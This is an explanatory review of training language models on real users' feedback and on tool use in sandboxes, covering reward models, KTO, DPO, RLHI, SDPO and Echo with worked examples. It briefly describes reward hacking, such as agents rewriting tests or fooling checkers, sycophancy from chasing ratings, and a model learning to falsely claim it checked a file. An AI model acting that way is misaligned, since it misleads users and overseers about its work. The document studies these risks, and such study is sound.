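# Training AI on user feedback from deployment and on trial-and-error tool use in sandboxes

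## The two proposals and the ideas they rest on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire nearly all their abilities before the public uses them. A developer trains a model on a large amount of text, refines it with written examples and ratings from paid annotators, then freezes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and releases it. Two proposals would let models also learn from experience. The first would train a model on the reactions of real users. The second would have it try out software tools in an isolated environment and learn from the results.

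Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, follows the advice and writes back that the stain has spread. Ordinarily that message changes nothing beyond the conversation. Under the user-feedback proposal, the developer would collect millions of such reactions, convert each into a score and adjust the model's weights so that it gives fewer answers like the bad one. Deployment feedback is any signal from real users that can be used for training. It is explicit when the user chooses to give a rating, such as a thumbs-down, and implicit when the developer has to infer a rating from what the user says next, as with the complaint about the carpet.

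The tool proposal concerns AI agents, which are models that take actions through other software. Agents often have to use poorly documented tools. In one example from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark for learning across a series of tasks, the agent must answer questions about a database whose layout it doesn't know, and it may send exploratory queries before it answers. A query for a table of "customers" might return an error, and a query for the list of tables might then show that the right name is "clients". The layout changes over 40 tasks, so some of what the agent has learned becomes outdated. The benchmark only measures this kind of learning, whereas the proposal is to have agents practise it deliberately and keep what works.

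### How trial and error becomes training

Both proposals draw on reinforcement learning, which *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The model acts, by writing an answer or operating a tool, and receives a reward, which is a number that grades the result. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more probable, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. For example, if the policy writes four answers to one question, and two earn a reward of 1 while two earn 0, the average is 0.5. The algorithm then raises the probability of the two answers above the average and lowers that of the other two.

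No program can compute the reward for most of what people ask a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then uses its predictions as the reward for many answers that no human reads. In the standard formula, if one answer scores one point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that an annotator would prefer it.

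Reward models become unreliable on answers unlike their training examples. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the updated policy's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, commonly the same model before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the average, over the policy's own answers, of

reward − β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability)

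where β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer had a probability of 10% under the reference model and now has 40%, the logarithm is about 1.4. With β at 0.1, that answer loses 0.14 of its reward, so a tiny gain in reward cannot justify a large change in behaviour.

The age of the data also matters. On-policy data come from the same version of the model that the algorithm is updating. If a chatbot is updated on Monday night, Monday's conversations are no longer on-policy because they come from the previous version. They include mistakes the new version no longer makes and lack any new ones it has started making. Training on old logs is still possible. *Learning from Human Feedback*, an early overview from Google Research, called it a promising approach for deployed language systems and listed the obstacles.

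Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, such as asking a booking system for flights from Oslo to Rome on 3 May. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can make these calls and fail without affecting real systems. If the agent deletes every file on a practice server, the developer can restore the server. The reward in a sandbox may come from a program that checks, for example, whether a booking exists and has the right date, or from another model that reads a record of the attempt and grades it.

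All of these rewards can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. An agent rewarded for passing software tests may rewrite the tests. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up ratings may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Companies run A/B tests to see whether a newly trained version does better with the public. They randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare, for example, how many of the model's suggestions people keep. Because random assignment makes the two groups otherwise alike, any difference probably comes from the model. However, the company can't learn from the test whether the number of suggestions kept was the right thing to measure.

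### Weights, notes and forgetting

An agent may discover that a booking tool requires dates with the day before the month. It can record this in a notes file, a searchable memory or a rewritten description of the tool, all of which leave the model's weights unchanged. Alternatively, training can change the weights so that the model formats the dates correctly without a note in its context. Silver and Sutton count both as reinforcement learning, though the two differ greatly in practice.

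Memory outside the weights is already an ordinary product feature. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises "Active Memory", which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. The same device can absorb deployment feedback. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, paired models whose weights never change with a memory that condenses each episode into rules in plain language. Some runs received only verdicts of success or failure, others received corrections. In both, success rates climbed as the memory filled, while the same models without it stayed flat. (The three work for a firm called The Memory Company, and have an interest in the answer.)

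Notes take few resources to keep, and people can read and delete them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) emphasizes that a developer can remove a harmful document from a memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and condensing that text loses detail. On Snorkel AI's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.196 when it kept earlier tasks in its context, compared with 0.132 when it worked from a notepad.

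Learning in the weights avoids that limit but has another, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills because the same weights hold both. Researchers described the effect in small networks in the 1980s, and it persists. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model retained 19.3% of its first task after five later updates, compared with 84.8% when each update also included rehearsal of old material. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier findings that forgetting increases the further an update moves the model. The KL penalty limits that distance, so it also helps protect old skills. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, the researcher Andrew Lampinen adds that large models with extensive prior training forget much less than small ones. Otherwise, the later stages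 of training today's chatbots would undo the earlier ones.

Improvements stored as text can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. One method, which rewrites a model's standing instructions, raised accuracy on finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Reinforcement learning on the weights was the best of the eight at replacing outdated facts, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards. That makes it harder to use with user reactions, which are very noisy.

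Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else a model has learned, so further learning can erode its refusals as well as other skills, such as French. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this matters for regulators because evaluators test a fixed model, and their findings hold because users get that same model. If the weights change with use, the findings gradually become out of date.

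### The case for learning from use

The most obvious argument for training on user feedback is cost. Annotators charge for every rating, whereas people react to a product as they use it, without being paid. Tablan and colleagues say that agents meet opportunities to learn in every episode and discard nearly all of them. Recommendation systems have learned from user behaviour for years. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a system that keeps training on live user behaviour and regularly copies the new weights into the running service. The same article ranks the sources of human feedback and finds that the better sources supply less of it, with paid raters giving the best signal but the least data.

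Interconnects notes that paid raters are also often not the end users. A rater with a checklist may prefer a thorough answer when the user wanted two lines. Silver and Sutton call it "human prejudgement" when an expert grades an answer without seeing its consequences, and they argue that a model trained on such grades cannot discover anything its graders fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the effects of an action. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than an expert who has only read it.

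The argument is good, but it doesn't apply to most of the feedback a chat window can collect, which arrives before the user has tried the answer. Feedback is grounded when it reports a result, as in the message saying that the stain has spread. A user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up before cooking it is prejudging it as the expert did, but without the expertise.

The case for learning tools by trial and error is that tools change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that finished training in January and so has no information about software libraries released in March or the conventions of the team that uses it. Documentation helps only if someone keeps it up to date, whereas an agent that runs the tool can observe how it works now. Silver and Sutton observe that models first learned tool use largely from human examples and have since relied increasingly on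 execution feedback, where the model runs code and receives the result. Methods for tool exploration extend this approach to tools that nobody has explained.

### The dispute over continual learning

Both proposals come out of a larger debate about continual learning, a system's ability to keep improving throughout its use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, and they remained mediocre because he could not coach them as he would an employee. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others doubted that a solution was needed.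 The researcher Nathan Lambert expected larger systems to end up indistinguishable from human learners anyway, and *When Memories Get Good* outlines how long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation might substitute for changes to the weights.

When Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026, their disagreement centered on programming. Amodei saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, but thought that most of the economic gains would arrive without it. He pointed out that a model can read a whole codebase into its context and immediately have what a new employee needs six months to absorb. Patel replied that a codebase is a written external memory, which few other jobs have. Patel seems right, and his point is also the best argument for tool exploration, because reading is enough only where someone has accurately written down what the model needs to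 know.

In December 2025, Patel forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would soon ship something called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. So far 2026 has roughly matched that forecast. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece from October, still describes developers freezing a model's weights on release, and suggests that safety worries may be the reason. Some products, including Cursor's coding models, are trained on users' reactions, but in successive versions. Research on updating weights is progressing. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November experiment in which a model edited its own weights and raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, however,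 so the gains did not accumulate. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton had started a company to build AI that learns in real time.

Learning through notes has improved faster. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has agents play an obscure card-based game ten times, with notes as their only way to keep specific information over the long run, and compares them with agents that get two attempts. In July 2026, the extra practice either made no difference or lowered scores. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three more. An outside audit in July had found that agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected, which may explain the poor early scores.

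Developers can pursue both proposals before this dispute is resolved. They can collect a week of user reactions and train the next version on them, and an agent can record what a tool did.

### Who judges the result

Both proposals base the reward on what happened when the model acted, rather than on an annotator's opinion of how it should act. With deployment feedback, a person judges the result, and the model's output can sway that person. In a sandbox, a program or another model judges it. Flattery has no effect on a program that checks a date, but the program checks only what its author thought to include.

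The two proposals therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. For user feedback, researchers can prove that a policy that maximises approval will mislead people under stated assumptions, but the proof doesn't show how often real users fit those assumptions. Conversation logs show how often people react and to what, but not how training on those reactions would change a model. In experiments with simulated users, researchers do train the model, and they know each user's interests because they wrote them, though real people may not behave like the simulated ones. A/B tests observe real people, on measures that the company chose. For tool use, benchmark studies compare an agent's success before and after practice, and records of training runs can reveal agents that fooled the checker. Only trials on live or altered tools can show whether a skill works outside the sandbox.

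## How user reactions are turned into training updates

Deployment feedback arrives as clicks, edits and written comments, but a training algorithm needs a number, a pair of answers or a text to imitate. How much of a complaint reaches the model's weights depends on how the feedback is converted. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant which port number the test server uses. The assistant could open the project's configuration file, but instead it replies, "Port 8080, the usual default." The user answers, "no, check the file first". The file lists port 9000. A developer could convert this exchange into a low score, a pair of answers or a change in the probability of each word, and the model would learn something different in each case.

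Developers began training chatbots on user reactions before ChatGPT. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites an early chatbot that extracted new training examples from its own conversations. Meta later trained BlenderBot 3x, a research chatbot, on conversations with members of the public and on their feedback.

### Ratings, behaviour and words

Ratings are the easiest signal to read. If a user gives the answer "Port 8080" a thumbs-down, the developer learns that the user disliked it, but not why. The user also has to stop working to give the rating. Kongsilp cites earlier research in which implicit signals proved more useful than star ratings for machine translation.

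Users' behaviour provides feedback without any extra effort on their part. They accept or ignore a suggestion, keep or delete the text, press retry, or leave, and the software can log all of this. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant at Tencent Cloud with over 10,000 daily users, whose editors each request an average of 273 code completions a day. That gives about 2.7 million chances a day to record what a developer did with a suggestion. But behaviour is often ambiguous, since someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

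The user's next message can be the most informative signal if it concerns the answer. Most public research on such messages uses WildChat, a log of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday needs than LMSYS-chat-1M, a log from a site where people compare models.

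Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used broader categories that count clarifying or refining a request as feedback. Their figures imply that about 36% of messages after the opening request were new attempts at a request, with feedback, and under 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were such attempts.

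Praise is therefore rare, and it is also unreliable. Kongsilp trained small Qwen3 models every night on that day's attempts at online shopping tasks, keeping only those that a separate classifier labeled successful based on simulated users' replies. An early classifier labeled "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with over 90% confidence. A later version still labeled polite resignation as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The final classifier labeled their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

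### Training a reward model on reactions

The simplest approach is to label each reaction as approval or disapproval and train a reward model to predict the label. The reward model gives an answer a score, r, and the logistic function σ(r) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−r) converts the score into a probability of approval. Training minimises

−log σ(r) if the user approved, or −log(1 − σ(r)) if the user disapproved.

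A score of 2 means a predicted 88% chance of approval. If the user approves, the loss is 0.13. If the user does not approve, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the score for similar answers. This method needs only one answer and one reaction, whereas ordinary RLHF needs an annotator to compare two answers. The developer then runs reinforcement learning on the predicted scores, with the usual KL penalty. Meta has built such a reward model from the Love Reactions its users give to chatbot messages.

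To make finer distinctions, Peng and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sort follow-up messages by their wording into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral messages and numbered the other categories from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds 1, exceeds 2 and exceeds 3, then adds all three to 1. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. This method preserves the order of the categories without assuming equal gaps between them.

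Much of the work went into cleaning the labels. Because praise was so scarce, the researchers relabelled as positive about 12,310 neutral messages that closely resembled a positive message within two turns. They also corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset of 186,000 examples, where users had complained after ChatGPT rightly refused a request. Without the refusal corrections, the smaller reward model learned to penalize proper refusals, and its accuracy at preferring them to harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

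Peng and colleagues built reward models on Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on real users' logged reactions to ChatGPT's answers rather than Qwen3's. The larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model chooses the correct answer over one with a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older test, the larger model scored 86.0%, while seven of the eight conventional models scored between 89.0% and 95.1%. Real users' reactions can therefore replace annotators' comparisons for some purposes, but the claim of "comparable or even superior" performance overstates the RewardBench result. For the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced better reward models. Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train a policy, which improved at mathematics,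 following instructions and creative writing.

In the exchange about the port, the classifier would probably label the user's reply as an error correction, and "Port 8080, the usual default" would become an example with a score of 2 out of 4. The score doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. If thousands of users object to guesses, the reward model may learn to give low scores to answers that the assistant hasn't checked, but also to short answers if most of the guesses were short.

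### Learning from single good and bad examples

A developer can also skip the reward model, usually with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of answers. Let r now stand for the logarithm in the KL penalty, log(new probability ÷ reference probability). DPO minimises −log σ(β(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer)), where β again limits how far the policy moves. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. But a user who clicks thumbs-down on "Port 8080" has seen no other answer, so there is no pair to train on.

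Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, solved this with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They drew on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Instead of comparing an answer with a rejected alternative, KTO compares it with a general reference point, z₀. The loss is the average of λ − v over all examples, where

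v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good example, and

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

The value v is high when a good answer has become more probable than the reference point, or a bad one less probable. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples count. The λ in the loss is the weight for the example's type, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero.

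The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence, the average of r over the policy's own answers. If β is 0.1, both weights are 1, training has raised r for a good answer to 20 and z₀ is 5, then v is σ(1.5), or 0.82, and the loss is 0.18. If a crude change to the policy has also raised z₀ to 20, v is only 0.5, the same as before training began. To lower the loss, the policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from its other answers. Measuring z₀ properly would require generating many new answers, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. They use zero if the average is negative.

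The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so examples with an extreme r have little effect on KTO's updates. This helps with user feedback because, when a user is recorded as liking an answer to which the policy now assigns a very low probability, the label may well be wrong. However, correct examples that are hard to learn may also have little effect.

When good and bad examples are unequal in number, they need different weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad. Peng and colleagues found 17 negative messages for every positive one, and at that ratio each good example would count 17 to 25 times as much as a bad one. A single polite "thanks" for a failed answer could then outweigh 17 real complaints. The most lopsided data in the KTO experiments had ten bad examples for each good one, and a 7-billion-parameter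 Llama model trained on that data still did better than one trained with DPO on the complete data.

KTO also did better in most of the other comparisons. It matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. In the test closest to real feedback, with only one rated answer per prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with KTO won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers. The DPO version, trained on more than three times as much data, won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. However, the feedback came from existing preference datasets that the researchers had split into single examples, so the results don't show how well KTO works with the errors in deployment feedback. Researchers have since used KTO to study those errors by repeating it over several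 rounds with simulated users.

When users give contradictory preferences for the same prompt, KTO makes the majority's choice more probable relative to the minority's, provided good and bad examples have equal weight. DPO can favour the minority's choice if the reference model already favoured it. Following the majority makes sense if the minority is mistaken, but not if people simply want different things. Jin and colleagues found that, among 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% preferred expansive answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones.

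A single score also loses the content of the feedback. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, observe that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8. They train a model to produce each answer given both the prompt and the feedback the answer received. After training, the developer asks the model for an answer that would receive praise. With this method, the model learns "Port 8080" as an example of the kind of answer to which people reply "no, check the file first".

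### Rewriting the answer

A complaint often contains enough information to produce a better answer, which can be paired with the original answer for DPO. *WildFeedback* (2024) identified messages in WildChat that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction and used them to build a preference dataset of 20,281 examples. It reports that models trained on this dataset matched users' preferences better.

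Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed the approach into Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which has two variants. In User-Guided Rewrites, a language model first finds the messages in which users try again with feedback. The model being trained then uses each message to revise its earlier answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision to the original. The prompt also includes a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences, such as a liking for statistics, that a model has written from that person's past conversations. The model can therefore learn that a revision suits one kind of user without making it the default for everyone.

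User-Based Rewards covers requests that received no feedback. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the persona. The best and worst answers become a pair for DPO. The user's reaction affects this training only indirectly, through the history summarised in the persona.

Both variants started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used messages from real WildChat users. The rewrite variant used messages from 1,268 users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had Llama write new assistant replies to fit between the users' messages. The complaints are real, but they refer to ChatGPT's answers, which are no longer in the data. For the main evaluation, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's history into account. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests how well models follow instructions in general, without using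 any user history.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the feedback or earlier answer | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-Based Rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting answers from scratch, without the users' feedback, produced most of the improvement, gaining 13.8 points on the main evaluation. Adding the feedback gained another 5.7 points there and half a point on AlpacaEval. Personas mattered more when the judge considered only personalization, where they raised the reward-model variant from 52.7% to 61.0%. Ten participants preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

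RLHI also depends on a conventional reward model to remove bad rewrites. In a separate comparison, User-Guided Rewrites gained 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 without it. To improve reasoning, Jin and colleagues had simulated users point out faulty steps in 10,000 mathematical solutions without correcting them. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

In the port example, a good rewrite would begin by opening the configuration file. Training the assistant to prefer that rewrite to the original would teach it to look before answering, which is much more specific feedback than a low score. However, a model that rewrites old conversations may have no access to the user's file. It could write "I've checked the file, and the port is 8080", and a reward model that can't open the file either might score this above the original. The assistant would then learn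 to claim that it had checked when it hadn't. DPO also trains on every difference between the two answers, so if the rewrite is longer and begins with an apology, the assistant may learn to write longer answers and apologize first.

### Using the next message as hindsight

Language models can often correct a mistake once a user has pointed it out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to train a model without a rewrite or a reward model. Its method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities, and in SDPO the same model fills both roles.

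After the user replies, the developer gives the model the original conversation again, this time with the reply included as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It goes through its original answer and calculates, at each point, how probable the next word would have been with the user's message and without it. (Strictly, these are tokens, which may be parts of words.) The training signal for a word is

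log(probability with the message ÷ probability without it).

Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the user's next message towards those it assigns with it, so that the model responds as if it had seen the message in advance.

Suppose the assistant originally had a 60% probability of starting its answer with "Port" and a 10% probability of opening the file. With "no, check the file first" in its context, these might become 5% and 80%. The signal is about −2.5 for "Port" and +2.1 for opening the file, so training makes guessing less likely and checking more likely. The probability of a word such as "the" later in the answer might hardly change, so training would barely affect it. The model learns to check first, but it doesn't learn that the port is 9000, because the user never mentioned the number.

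Irrelevant replies should have little effect on training. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a draft email with the message "What is 27*4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email. They also showed that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. SDPO therefore optimises for the user's satisfaction without anyone calculating a reward. They warn that SDPO cannot distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

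The main experiments used about 14,000 real conversations from the WildFeedback dataset. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests, with gains such as 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the researchers used random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The only other training method they tried on these data was imitating the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. This is a weak baseline because many of those answers came from older models and had displeased the users.

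These data were not on-policy, because ChatGPT had written the answers. Cursor avoids this problem by collecting fresh reactions to each version of its coding model. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested on-policy learning, but only with simulated users. Qwen3-4B adapted to a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, and after 50 interactions it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

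*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines hindsight with a score. A judge model reads each answer and the message that follows it, then votes several times on whether the answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes an ordinary reward. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. For the port question, the score would be −1 and the hint might be "Open the configuration file before answering." As in SDPO, training uses the model's probabilities with the hint as the target. A message such as "thanks, looks good" yields only a score.

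Vague hints can make training unstable by pulling the model towards words it would rarely use. Wang and colleagues therefore consider several candidate hints and choose the one that changes the model's most probable words least. They also cap the size of the signal for each word.

Qwen3-32B simulated all the users in the personalization tests. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The measure was how many sessions Qwen3-4B-Thinking needed before its first reply satisfied a user three times in a row. A single model learning from all three users needed an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two memory systems that left the weights unchanged needed 14.5 and 14.9. When a separate model learned from each user,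 training with scores and hints took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1. For a single user, the memory systems therefore worked about as quickly as training, at least for preferences as simple as avoiding bold text or writing more than 100 tokens.

The same system can treat a tool's output as a reaction. An error message from a terminal, like a user's complaint, can supply both a score and a hint, so the two proposals can share a training method.

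A user's message may also mix corrections that every user would want with personal preferences and unrelated requests. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates these before training. A "Fix" is something that any valid answer needs, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy with a kitchen. Anything else, such as a request for an unrelated poem, is "Null" and has no effect. Fixes change the model's default behaviour through a version of SDPO. Specs train a second component that runs after the model has drafted an answer and decides whether a refinement would suit the task. "Check the file first" would probably count as a Fix, because an answer about the server's port has to agree with the file.

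Li and colleagues also gave SDPO a harder test on MemoryBench, using feedback from simulated users. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6, and lowered that of Ministral3-14B, a Mistral model, from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method reached 55.9 and 53.2. The gains were smaller on real conversations. When the Ministral model was trained on the WildChat data that Peng and colleagues had prepared, its win rate against the logged answers rose by only about one point, though its IFEval score rose by almost four. One likely reason is that the real feedback was less useful. Only 50.4% of tasks in the real data had feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 97.0% in the simulated data. Results from simulated users, including the fast personalization in the two hindsight studies, may therefore overstate the gains to expect with real users.

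Personalization can also combine hindsight with notes. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), the model keeps a list of hypotheses about the user's preferences. This list is in context both when the model sees the user's next message and when it doesn't, so training only has to teach the model how to act on the preferences already written there.

### Training on what the user kept

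Dong and colleagues built Echo for code completion, where an assistant suggests text at the cursor as a programmer types. Echo learns from the code the programmer ends up with rather than from their opinion of the suggestion. When the assistant makes a suggestion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. The programmer may accept the suggestion, edit it or write something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats whatever is now between those two sections as the correct answer.

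That text is often much too long for one suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical unit. Another model removes faulty code, passwords and examples where it is unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. The assistant then learns by imitation, without a reward, to produce the remaining text from the surrounding code. The loss does not include its original suggestion. If the port question had arisen in an editor, Echo would have learned from the 9000 that the programmer eventually typed, not from "no, check the file first".

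This makes Echo's signal better grounded than a thumbs-up, in Silver and Sutton's sense, because programmers have to deal with the consequences of the code they keep. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes keep a quick workaround. The method also needs a finished product that the software can observe, and most conversations don't produce one.

The users were programmers at Tencent Cloud. Dong and colleagues started from a version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that had been further trained on code, and used 50,000 examples for their main training. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for Echo. The team kept changing its data processing during the five months and did not measure the rise with an A/B test, so other changes may have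 contributed. Echo also learned when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate by removing suggestions that people would have ignored. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

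## Why a reward from users can rise without serving them

People who click thumbs-up may be right or wrong about an answer, but training raises their ratings in either case. A simple model of a rating helps to explain when this also serves the user:

observed feedback = true value + bias + noise

A user's rating reflects the answer's true value, meaning how much it really helps, along with noise and bias. Noise is random error, as when a user is in a bad mood or hits the wrong button, and it cancels out over many ratings. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as rating confident answers too highly. Training compares answers with one another, so a bias does harm only if it raises the ratings of some kinds of answer more than others.

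### More data removes noise but leaves bias

Suppose an answer has a true value of 0.5, its confident tone biases ratings upward by 0.2, and noise typically moves a single rating by 0.4 in either direction. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, to about 0.04 after 100 ratings and 0.004 after 10,000. The average settles at 0.7 because every rating includes the bias, so collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong value.

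Noise is still a serious obstacle for small companies, because so few users react. An A/B test needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

responses from each version, where p is the share of responses that get a reaction and d is the absolute difference the developer hopes to detect. The factor of 16 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 0.1% of responses get a thumbs-up and the new version might raise that by a tenth, then p is 0.001, d is 0.0001 and n is about 1.6 million. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day would need 320 days to test both versions. One that gives 100 million a day would need less than an hour. (The formula treats responses as independent, so a test needs more of them if the same people supply many.)

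Even without bias, extra data brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence from the reference model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that gain by about 41% if log M stays below K. In their experiments, they trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 pairs of answers, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. The same curve fitted well even when random errors reversed a third of the labels. But those errors were most common when two answers were nearly equal in quality, and they didn't favour any style of answer.

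### Where the bias comes from

People who rate an answer are not a random sample of those who read it. Suppose 95% of users are satisfied with an answer. If one in 1,000 satisfied users rates it and one in 50 dissatisfied users does, slightly more than half of the ratings will be negative. A new version of the model could raise the share of positive ratings without improving any answer, for example by ending with a cheerful request for a thumbs-up, if satisfied users respond to it more often than dissatisfied ones.

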